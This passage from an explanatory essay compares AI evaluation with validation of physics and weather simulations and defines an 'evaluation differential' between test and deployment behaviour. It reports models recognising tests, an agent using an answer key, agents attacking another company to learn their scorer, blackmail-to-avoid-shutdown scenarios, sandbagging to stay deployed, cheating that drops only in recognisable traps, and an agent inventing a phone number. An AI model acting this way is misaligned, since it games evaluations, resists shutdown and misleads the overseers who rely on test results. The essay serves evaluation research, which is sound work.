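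Rates of misbehaviour also varied during a single deployment, and for the typical behaviour this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Some of it may have come from OpenAI's own changes, such as updates to the model's standing instructions. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, which would reduce the difference between past and future use but also provide fewer examples.

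Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because their next step depends on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In an experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a second language model simulated the tools' responses, and a third tried to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. At first, the third model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. Sessions that look alike to a language model could still differ in how often they contain misbehaviour, so the researchers also compared those rates and found them similar.

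Outside testers do not have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a surprisingly small increase for data two or three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected with agentic work as for the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's average error of a factor of 3.6 for all misaligned behaviours, which include those six. The 37-fold figure is based on raw rates, so a behaviour that almost never appeared in WildChat could account for much of it. Whatever the exact difference, one would expect larger errors for agents because WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools.

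### When a grader makes the measurement

In Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation, measurement errors average zero, so taking more measurements reduces their effect. Errors that lean in one direction do not cancel. In physics too, an instrument can have an uncorrected constant bias, which then becomes part of the estimated discrepancy. When a grader looks for rare behaviour, even a few false alarms can outnumber the real cases, as in the earlier example of a judge certifying a 1% failure rate.

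If the same grader is used before and after release, its false alarms make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose that a grader detects every real case and wrongly flags 50 responses in 100,000. The true rate is 10 per 100,000 in the simulation and 30 in deployment, so the forecast is wrong by a factor of 3. The grader flags about 60 and 80, so the forecast appears to be wrong by a factor of only 1.3.

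The size of this effect is limited because a grader's false-alarm rate cannot be much higher than the reported rate. GPT-5.4's rate for extremist content was 4.6 per 100,000, so that grader could have raised only a few false alarms. The rate for fabricated facts was 322.3, so its grader could have raised many more. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but they note that the procedure that produced their rates may be imperfect.

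A grader's detection rate can also differ between models. Several of the graders read the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. For instance, they count a fabricated fact when the model presents something as true but its reasoning indicates otherwise. If a later model wrote down less of its reasoning, the reported rate would fall even if the behaviour stayed the same. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

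The choice of grader can also favour one developer. Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI model judge responses from 15 models built by four developers, and they acknowledge that it may have been "marking its own homework". Replacing it with an older OpenAI model, o3, reversed the order of only five of the 105 pairs of models. The ranking therefore does not depend on one particular judge, but both judges could share a preference for OpenAI's models.

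### Open-ended tasks

Counting cases of harassment gives testers a number to compare, but much of the work people give to AI systems has no such number. If a code puts a glacier's speed at 280 metres a year and satellites measure 300, the gap is 20 metres a year. If a user asks for a business plan, there is no single correct plan to compare it with, and two good plans may have less in common than a good one and a bad one. A grader can mark each plan out of ten, but if a new version of the grader marks differently, its marks can't be compared with the older ones.

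New versions of the AI system cause a related problem. A glaciologist who updates a simulation code can rerun it against the same satellite measurements. OpenAI can likewise replay old conversations with a new model, but the counterpart to the satellite measurements is that model's actual rate of misbehaviour, which is available only after its release. By then the developer is usually working on the next model.

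Knowing the discrepancy's shape in advance could make up for the shortage of data, as it did for the simple machine, where friction can only reduce the work done. Nobody knows a comparable rule for the gap between tests and deployment. The 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 erred in both directions, with 12 too low, seven too high and one correct to the precision published.

The error also changes from one release to the next, except in a few cases. Harassment is one exception, with actual rates 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7 times the forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Applying Kennedy and O'Hagan's scale factor $\rho$, estimated from the first two releases, would have raised the third forecast from 36.5 to about 68 per 100,000, much closer to the actual 63.4. For sexual content, however, the three ratios were 0.8, 2.3 and 1.2. Williams and colleagues published forecasts for all three releases for nine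 kinds of forbidden content, and the same correction would have improved the GPT-5.4 forecast for four kinds and made it worse for five. Some of this instability is probably sampling noise, since a forecast of 1.3 cases per 100,000 from about 200,000 conversations is based on only two or three cases.

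## When the system under test reacts to the test

A physics simulation code gives the same output whether or not anyone will compare it with data. A glacier code, for example, has no input that records whether a satellite was measuring the ice, so its errors in measured years are good evidence about its errors in similar years without measurements. Engineers rarely need to state the assumption that testing doesn't change a code's behavior, because it is nearly always true.

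A language model does receive information of this kind, since the wording of the task, the tools on offer and the names of files can all differ between a test and ordinary use. If the model's behaviour depends on such differences, 300 test runs without a failure still put the failure rate in tests below about 1%, but they put no limit on the rate in ordinary use. The model then acts as if it had a backdoor whose trigger is the absence of test cues. Unlike the trigger for an ordinary backdoor, which almost never occurs in normal use, this one would be present in nearly every real conversation.

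### The evaluation differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give the size of this effect a definition. A context is everything wrapped around a task, including the standing instructions, the message format, the tools and incidental cues such as a benchmark's typical layout. Let $P_T(x)$ be the average score for some behaviour when task $x$ appears in test-like contexts, and $P_D(x)$ the average when the same task appears in contexts like those of deployment. The evaluation differential is

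$$\mathrm{ED}_x[P]=P_T(x)-P_D(x)$$

and averaging it over tasks gives the differential for a whole suite. Each behaviour has its own, so a model could write equally good code in both contexts and deceive users in only one. The grader must also give the same response the same score in both contexts, or a change in the grading would look like a change in the model.

The definition covers any dependence on context that matters to a safety claim. It doesn't mention awareness, so even sensitivity to wording counts. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found that its measure of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, differed by 24 points between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts.

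A tester cannot work out the differential from an average score alone. Suppose half the runs use test-like contexts and half use deployment-like ones. A model that scores 1 in every test-like context and 0 in every deployment-like one averages 0.5, and so does a model that scores 0.5 in every context. The differential is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second.

The proof assumes a favorable case, in which the tester has runs from both test and deployment contexts and could recover the differential by separating them. A suite made entirely of test-like prompts has no deployment runs, so no reanalysis of its results can recover the differential.

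The differential can also turn a reassuring result into a false one. In an invented example, a model schemes (secretly works against its developers' intentions) in 5% of test runs, and the developer wants to claim that the rate in use is at most 10%. Other evidence suggests that the differential is −20 percentage points, because the model suppresses scheming in tests. The rate in use is then

$$P_D=P_T-\mathrm{ED}=0.05-(-0.20)=0.25$$

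The claim would survive a differential of −5 points but nothing larger in that direction.

To compare behaviours measured on different scales, Vishwarupe and colleagues also divide the differential by the pooled standard deviation of the scores. In this example that gives about −0.58, which is conventionally a medium effect. The measure is misleading for rare behaviour. If a harmful answer appears once in 100,000 test runs and once in 1,000 real conversations, the result is only about −0.04, although the rate is a hundred times higher in the conversations.

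More test runs cannot reveal the evaluation differential, because even an unlimited number would determine $P_T$ but not $P_D$. More measurements likewise could not separate a code's parameters from its discrepancy. But testing itself produces the differential, whereas friction slowed the simple machine whether or not anyone measured it. The differential can therefore change when testers change their methods, or when a new model has learned about those methods from its training data.

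### Signs that models recognise tests

In March 2026, Anthropic published an incident report on Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research. As Vishwarupe and colleagues summarise it, the model noticed that the questions were unusually specific and had many constraints, inferred that they came from BrowseComp, then found the answer key and used it. The benchmark was supposed to measure skill at finding things online, and the model used that skill to find the answers to the test itself. Real users' questions come with no answer key, so the differential was probably positive on the affected questions, meaning that the score overstated what the model would do for a user. Nobody has published a comparison with ordinary research requests that would show how large the differential was.

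In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked another AI company, apparently in large part to learn how their scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator.

A model that recognizes a test does not always say so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to look for this recognition in activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written explanation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic applied this method to a test in which Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In some runs where Claude did not blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test,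 the explanations still included phrases such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

The explanations showed signs of test recognition on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, and in 16% of runs in a test for destructive actions during coding. Claude never said it suspected a test in the destructive-actions runs. The explanations showed such signs in less than 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

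That last figure suggests that the method seldom raises false alarms on ordinary chats. Such chats are a weaker control for the coding tests, because they differ from coding tasks in many ways besides not being tests. Real coding sessions would be a better comparison. The explanations can also be wrong. Some describe details that were not in the text, and a false statement about the model's reasoning is harder to catch than one about its input. Anthropic therefore reads the explanations for recurring themes and looks for confirmation by other methods.

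A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied. At each model's best layer, the probe scored a random test prompt higher than a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results show that the information is present in the models but don't show whether the models use it.

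System cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's tests, now routinely report on whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. In about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 stated that it was in a test. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 made such statements significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. The percentages in these documents don't form a trend because the models, tests and definitions of recognition differ.

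### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently. The forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had never seen higher rates of stated recognition than in Meta's Muse Spark. The model named Apollo in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning traps. It still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed to stay in deployment.

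To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, experimenters have to vary that recognition while keeping the task the same. OpenAI and Apollo did this in 2025, in work led by Schoen. They had trained models not to scheme, and the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 across 26 tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made the models' written reasoning mention being tested more often. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and rarer when they inserted them. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement would remain in real use, because the models were still in test scenarios when the remarks were removed.

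Other experiments found smaller effects. Knecht and colleagues (2026) also added or removed statements in which the model says it is being tested, this time in reasoning models with published weights. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the answers changed little if at all. The models or the behaviour measured may explain the difference. Deleting a sentence about being tested may also leave the internal signal in place, in which case editing the text alone would underestimate the effect.

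Researchers can alter the internal signal instead. Anthropic suppressed it in Claude Opus 4.6, and the system card, as quoted in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports "modest increases" in certain kinds of behaviour, which the post interprets as misaligned. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who found that this kind of steering changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions across models. Testers therefore cannot assume that recognising a test always makes a model look safer.

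Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" so far from Sonnet 5 recognising tests. Its figures for the later Claude Mythos 5.2 are harder to interpret. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked recognising a test to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, but that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. A model that recognises a test might behave better, refuse to continue or just remark on it, and all three could count towards the 43%.

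*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that did measure a change. The experiment gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
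| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |

The author calls the work very tentative. It was done in a couple of days and covers one environment. The 27-point difference also doesn't measure the evaluation differential, because the task without the line was still an artificial trap. If Fable 5.2 recognised that in some of those runs, the rate in real work could be higher than 34%.

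On peralice's wider benchmark of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5, about 30%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from a different benchmark, whose grader had exploitable flaws. peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and that its conduct had improved only in environments it could identify as traps.

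### Volkswagen's emissions software

The closest engineering precedent is the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars. American regulators certified new cars by running them on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed schedule of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software used inputs such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect a test. It then ran the emission controls fully. On the road it reduced their effect, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

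More laboratory tests of the same kind would only have confirmed the good result. Researchers at West Virginia University instead fitted cars with portable instruments, drove them on public roads, and reported the results in 2014. Two Volkswagens that met the limit on the rollers emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit on the road. In effect, the researchers had measured an evaluation differential, using the same cars and the same pollutant in both contexts. The European Union has required road tests as well as laboratory tests for new types of car since 2017.

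Road tests of a few cars were enough because the excess emissions occurred on nearly every drive. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 conversations would appear safe in a comparable sample. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote the rule deliberately, so investigators could look for it in the software. Training can give a language model a similar rule that nobody wrote and that isn't in any line of code.

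### Making tests harder to recognise

One response is to make tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from deployment. They used a "realism win rate" to measure how hard it is to distinguish an audit transcript from real use. In audits for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring), the win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of hacking did not change significantly.

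That result could mean that recognising a test has little effect on reward hacking in the models tested. It could also mean that the improved audits were still so easy to recognise that both hacking rates came from models behaving as they do in tests. The second explanation remains possible because the win rate of 32.8% is well below the 50% expected if the two kinds of transcript were indistinguishable.

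Developers can also try to keep models from learning about the tests. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes filtering descriptions of particular evaluations, training environments and oversight methods out of training data. The case for this is mostly conceptual so far, and a model may still recognise a test from its general form, as Opus 4.6 did with BrowseComp's questions.

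Penalising a model for mentioning tests would be a worse idea. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that training can remove the mentions, or even the internal signal that a probe detects, without making the model's behaviour depend any less on context. Under Anthropic's written guidance, Claude may instead point out that something looks like a test, but should behave the same way regardless. If training achieved that, it would no longer matter whether Claude recognised a test, but someone would still have to measure the differential to confirm it.

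Tasks drawn from real use, such as OpenAI's replays of past conversations, avoid most of the artificial cues because actual users wrote the words. But they cover only situations that users have already brought about, and developers have no collection of real cases in which a model could blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. When a task exists only as a test, Vishwarupe and colleagues consider its differential impossible to estimate, because no one can construct a believable deployment version to compare it with.

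### Measuring the differential

Where a deployment version is possible, testers can measure in both contexts, as the West Virginia researchers did. Vishwarupe and colleagues set out a procedure for this. The tester writes down the exact safety claim, builds test-like and deployment-like versions of the same tasks, and asks people who don't know which is which to tell them apart. The tester then runs the same version of the model on both sets, computes the differential with an error bar, and removes suspected cues one at a time to see which matter.

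Detecting a difference between contexts takes few runs when the behaviour is common. With 100 independent runs in each context, rates of 5% and 25% differ by about four standard errors. For rare behaviour, separating a rate of one in 100,000 from five in 100,000 by just two standard errors takes about 150,000 runs in each context.

The comparison does have an advantage when the grader is imperfect. If a grader flags a share $t$ of real cases and a share $f$ of innocent ones, the flagged rate is $f+(t-f)P$, and subtracting one context from the other gives

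$$(t-f)(P_T-P_D)$$

The false alarms cancel only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates in both contexts. In that case, with $t=0.9$ and $f=0.05$, a true differential of −20 points would appear as −17.

A more serious difficulty is that the deployment-like version is also a test. If the model recognises both versions as tests, it will behave the same way in both, and the measured difference will be close to zero however large the real difference is. Human raters cannot rule this out, because a model may respond to cues that people do not notice. Volkswagen's critics avoided the problem by testing cars on real roads. The equivalent for a language model is to monitor it in actual deployment. This can only happen after release, and outsiders can rarely do it.

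The choice of deployment-like contexts is also open to dispute. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that outside auditors need to be able to challenge it, because a developer choosing alone could pick contexts that authorise what it already planned to do. Their paper applies the procedure only to published reports, none of which included the paired measurements needed to estimate a differential.

Testers can partly check whether a model reacts to being tested by suppressing its recognition of the test inside the network. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. They could tell that the method had worked because they had built in the difference. With an ordinary model, a tester who suppresses one signal and sees no change cannot be sure that the model isn't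 using another signal to recognise the test.

### Claims that survive

The remaining option is to claim less. What a tester can still say depends on the form of the claim:

| Claim | Example | What remains if behaviour may differ in use |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model can find this kind of security flaw | The claim stands for the conditions of the test |
| One-sided bound | Misbehaviour in use is no more common than in this test | The claim stands if evidence shows that the test provokes more misbehaviour than ordinary use |
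| Rate | The model completes 70% of users' requests | The rate holds for the test; if the direction of the differential is known, it also limits the rate in use from one side |
| Threshold | The model schemes in fewer than 10% of real tasks | The claim may be false even though the test result satisfies it |

Vishwarupe and colleagues would say the OpenAI and Apollo result shows that the training reduced covert actions under the reported test conditions, but cannot by itself establish that the reduction lasts when the model is in use.

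The claim that a model can do something is the most secure kind, because one success proves it regardless of what the model would do elsewhere. The claim must still describe accurately what the model did. On the affected BrowseComp questions, Opus 4.6 showed that it could find an answer key, not that it could do the research. The claim that a model cannot do something is less secure, because a model that recognises a test of dangerous skills might hold back. Claims about what a model can do are therefore better for showing that it is dangerous than for showing that it is safe.

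A developer who wants to release a model usually needs a threshold or a bound. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The one-sided bound looks like the best substitute, since a tester can make a scenario more tempting than anything in ordinary use, but it could fail because more tempting scenarios are easier to recognise as tests. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could then misbehave less in those scenarios than in ordinary use.

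## From tested conditions to untested ones

A system that behaves the same way in tests and in use may still have to work under untested conditions. Simulation scientists distinguish a model's validation domain, the conditions under which they have compared it with data, from its application domain, the conditions under which they will use it. Jakeman and colleagues point out that the application domain usually involves more complex processes and has scarcer data. For example, no data exist yet for Humboldt Glacier in 2100.

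### Testing parts before the whole

The 1998 AIAA guide recommended building up to the full system through a hierarchy of tests. For a jet engine, an engineer might first check the code against air flowing over a heated plate, then a flame in a simple burner, then a real combustion chamber, and finally the whole engine. Experimenters can control and measure nearly everything in the first test, but much less in the last.

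The simple tests matter because a good result for the whole engine could come from two errors that cancel at the tested altitude but might not at another. Tests of the parts aren't enough on their own, though, because in some engines the flame and the pressure waves in the chamber reinforce each other until the engine shakes, which a test of the flame alone would not reveal.

### Laws that hold outside the data

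*Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) explains why some physical models can support predictions of quantities nobody has measured. These models combine highly reliable theory, such as the conservation of mass, with less reliable "embedded models", such as a formula for friction. The paper puts the discrepancy term in the embedded models instead of adding it to the output.

The basketball that the National Research Council's committee mentioned shows the difference. Suppose its drag grows with the square of its speed and its terminal speed is 21 metres per second. Drag then adds 0.05 seconds to a drop from 10 metres and 0.61 seconds to a drop from 50 metres. An analyst who extends those two delays in a straight line will predict a delay of 1.31 seconds from 100 metres, but the true delay is 1.72 seconds. An analyst who includes drag in Newton's second law and estimates its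 strength from the same drops will predict 1.72 seconds, and can also predict the flight of a ball thrown upwards, even though nobody has tested such a throw.

The second analyst still depends on the drag formula. A real ball's drag can fall sharply above a certain speed, and drops at lower speeds would not reveal this. In Greenland, mass and momentum will still be conserved in 2100, but today's friction formula may not hold once meltwater has spread under more of the ice.

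### The objection that validation is impossible

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where every component is known. A groundwater model is open because it needs the properties of rock in every grid cell, and hydrologists usually measure them in only a few places and at a much smaller scale.

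If such a model fails a test, the fault may lie in the theory or in any of its accompanying assumptions. A different model might have fitted just as well as one that passes, or errors might have cancelled. Concluding from a pass that the model is true would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it is raining because someone who promised to stay at home if it rained is at home.

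The paper also criticises a common two-step procedure, in which hydrologists fit a model to half the data and test it on the other half. The test usually goes badly, so they adjust the model again, and the second half becomes part of the calibration. A developer who keeps revising an AI system after checking its score on the same benchmark has the same problem. Even a model that fits past data well may predict poorly, because small errors in the inputs can grow over longer periods and the conditions can change. One of the paper's examples was the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, whose safety depended on predictions over thousands of years.

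Rykiel (1996) noted that ecologists had called validation both essential and impossible. Much of this disagreement comes from differing definitions. Oreskes and colleagues were attacking definitions like the US Department of Energy's, which required a validated model to reflect "the behavior of the real world". Under the engineering definition, a model need only be accurate enough for a stated use, which philosophers of science call adequacy for purpose. A fall-time formula that ignores air resistance is false, but it is adequate for timing a bowling ball dropped from a tower. Oreskes and colleagues accept that their objection also applies to every scientific hypothesis, and they allow that many varied successes make a model more probable.

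The engineering definition therefore survives the objection when the stated use is inside the validation domain. Outside that domain, changing the definition doesn't help much, because no measurement can show that the model is accurate enough. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) were confident about verification but called validation the major bottleneck.

### What an AI system lacks

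A language model has parts, but there is no hierarchy of tests for them like the jet engine's. Nobody can specify what each layer should compute for a given question, and no known rule predicts performance on a legal dispute from separate scores in reading, arithmetic and law. An agent's calculator or search tool can be tested alone, but that doesn't test when the model uses it or what the model does with the result. No known law constrains a language model's answers the way conservation of mass constrains a jet engine simulation. The network's arithmetic is reliable, but it places almost no limit on the content of the answers.

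A stated purpose is easier to supply, at least for a narrow product. Developers of automated cars define an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which a car is supposed to drive itself. Lin and colleagues argue that this domain is part of any safety claim, so extending the claim to snow or to another city requires new evidence. A general-purpose assistant has no comparable boundary. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly because a frontier system's abilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the other systems it interacts with. It adds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

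### Storms missing from the training data

Learned weather models fall between these cases. Their training data obey the laws of physics, but most of the models contain no equations that enforce them. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how far such a model can go beyond its training data. They trained FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015 with different samples removed, then tested it on Category 5 storms, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

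| Samples removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping all strong storms | About the same |
| All containing a storm of Category 3 to 5 | Far too weak |
| Those containing such storms in one ocean basin | Some skill in that basin, though less than with all the data |

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the researchers made 255 forecasts with each version of the model. They trained five networks per version, each from a different random seed, and ran each network from 51 starting conditions. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centre, and in these data a Category 5 storm falls below about 970 hectopascals. Nearly all the forecasts reached Category 5 when the training data included strong storms, but without those storms every forecast had Lee weakening at first, and its pressure never fell below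 980. That was barely beyond the lowest tropical pressure in the training data, 988, and the model's output gave no sign that anything was wrong.

A standard test would not have revealed the weakness either. The version trained without strong storms forecast global weather, weaker storms and even the tracks of strong storms about as well as the full version did. Its validation domain left out the strong storms, which matter most to someone deciding whether to evacuate.

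The partial success across ocean basins suggests how a model can sometimes predict local weather that it has never seen. In April 2024 a storm brought the area around Dubai an average of 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, when the most in the training data for that area was 33. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that two models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33. The training data contained similar storms with as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and further experiments suggested that the models had learned from those, which the researchers call translocation. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms to a stronger one.

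### A dispute about record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, reported that the European Centre's physics-based model was better than leading AI models at forecasting heat, cold and wind that broke local records. The AI models' forecasts fell further short when records were broken by larger margins, which looked like a failure to extrapolate.

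Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even a perfect forecast of the average would show this pattern. Suppose that on many days the possible temperatures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. A model trained to predict the average will forecast 38°C each time. Days hotter than 41°C average 41.9°C, so the forecast for them is on average 3.9 degrees too low. For days hotter than 43°C, it is 5.6 degrees too low. The error grows because the days are selected by their outcomes.

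The fairer test measures how much probability a forecast gives to a record, and counts false alarms as well as misses. Van Velthoven and colleagues applied this test to four AI ensembles and the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, using records over land in 2022. The AI ensembles did better on heat and cold at almost every lead time, however far the record was exceeded. On wind, their advantage shrank for larger exceedances. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) also found AI ensembles better on record-breaking heat in every region considered, and station measurements confirmed this. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for most settings, even with older AI models that make a single forecast, after statistically correcting each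 model's output.

These results don't contradict the FourCastNet experiment. A record for one place in one month is often ordinary weather somewhere else, so translocation could explain much of the success. The FourCastNet experiment removed strong storms worldwide from the training data, so the model couldn't learn about them from another region. Simulation practice also has its own problem, because the "observations" in these studies are mostly reconstructions that combine measurements with a physical model. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that switching reconstructions could reverse the ranking of older AI models.

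### Forecasts checked every day

Weather forecasters, unlike the designers of a waste repository, find out within days whether they were right. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model trained on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones. For each test year, the training data stopped at the end of the previous year. The model's average error in a storm's position five days ahead was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the European Centre's ensemble.

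The model has also done well on storms that had not yet happened. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, reports that through 6 September 2026 DeepMind's track forecasts beat the US National Hurricane Center's official ones by as much as 30% at five days. The two were about level on intensity. The model's forecasts also varied more from one run to the next, which makes them harder to use when officials must decide whether to evacuate.

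This is stronger evidence than a test on old storms. It automatically meets Schwer's rule that experimenters should withhold their results from modellers, because nobody knows the answer when the forecast goes out. Each season also adds to the validation domain. But most storms in a season are of familiar kinds, and as Sun and colleagues note, tracks depend largely on large-scale winds that are not rare. The record therefore gives much more reason to trust the model's track forecasts next year than its forecast of a storm stronger than any in its training data.

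An average can also hide poor forecasts of unusual storms. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse for rare storms that turned suddenly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested newer models on storms from 2025. FGN, from Google DeepMind, forecast storm locations better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms, but the peak winds it predicted were too weak.

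Success with one learned model doesn't carry over to the next either. Local 10 reports that the European Centre's AI model had shown promise in forecasting storm tracks but was worse at forecasting intensity than simple averages of past storms. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the intensity error by two-thirds on storms from 2025. So far the correction applies only to the single forecast, not the ensemble.

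### Language models outside the test

Language models can show the same gap between tested and untested cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) reports that training Claude directly on cases like those in a test of its conduct improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. The improvement was real, but only within a very narrow validation domain.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what a system can do. If a task is specified precisely enough to grade automatically, developers can train on tasks like it, so the score may overstate how well the system does elsewhere. A system can also fail a benchmark for an incidental reason, such as a CAPTCHA. They propose adding a few long, messy tasks in real settings, where people may help the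 system past such obstacles and experts read the logs instead of relying on a score.

In the first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which was visible in the log but would not have appeared in a pass/fail result. The trial cost about $1,000. Writing the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

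An open-world evaluation shortens the step from validation to application by testing in the application domain, but its sample is tiny. One success in one attempt gives a 95% lower bound of only 5% on the success rate, and even that bound assumes that the attempt was typical. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such trials cannot be used to rank models or measure their reliability, and offer them as early warnings of what systems can do under favourable conditions. A trial is also hard to repeat, because the internet changes and may later contain an account of the solution.

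### What agreement between models is worth

Where no measurements exist, scientists often ask whether different models agree. Agreement among 20 models sounds like strong evidence, but its strength depends on whether they share mistakes. Suppose each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. The average of $n$ models then has an error variance of

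$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

which is the same as for the average of

$$n_{\rm eff}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.5, this is $20/10.5$, or about 1.9. Adding more models of the same kind can never raise it above $1/\rho=2$.

A shared error moves every model in the same direction, so the spread within the ensemble doesn't reveal it. On average, the variance among the models is only $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ is 1 degree, the standard deviation among the 20 models will typically be 0.71 degrees. An analyst who assumes the models are independent will divide this by $\sqrt{20}$ and report a standard error of 0.16 degrees. The true standard error is 0.72 degrees, more than four times as large.

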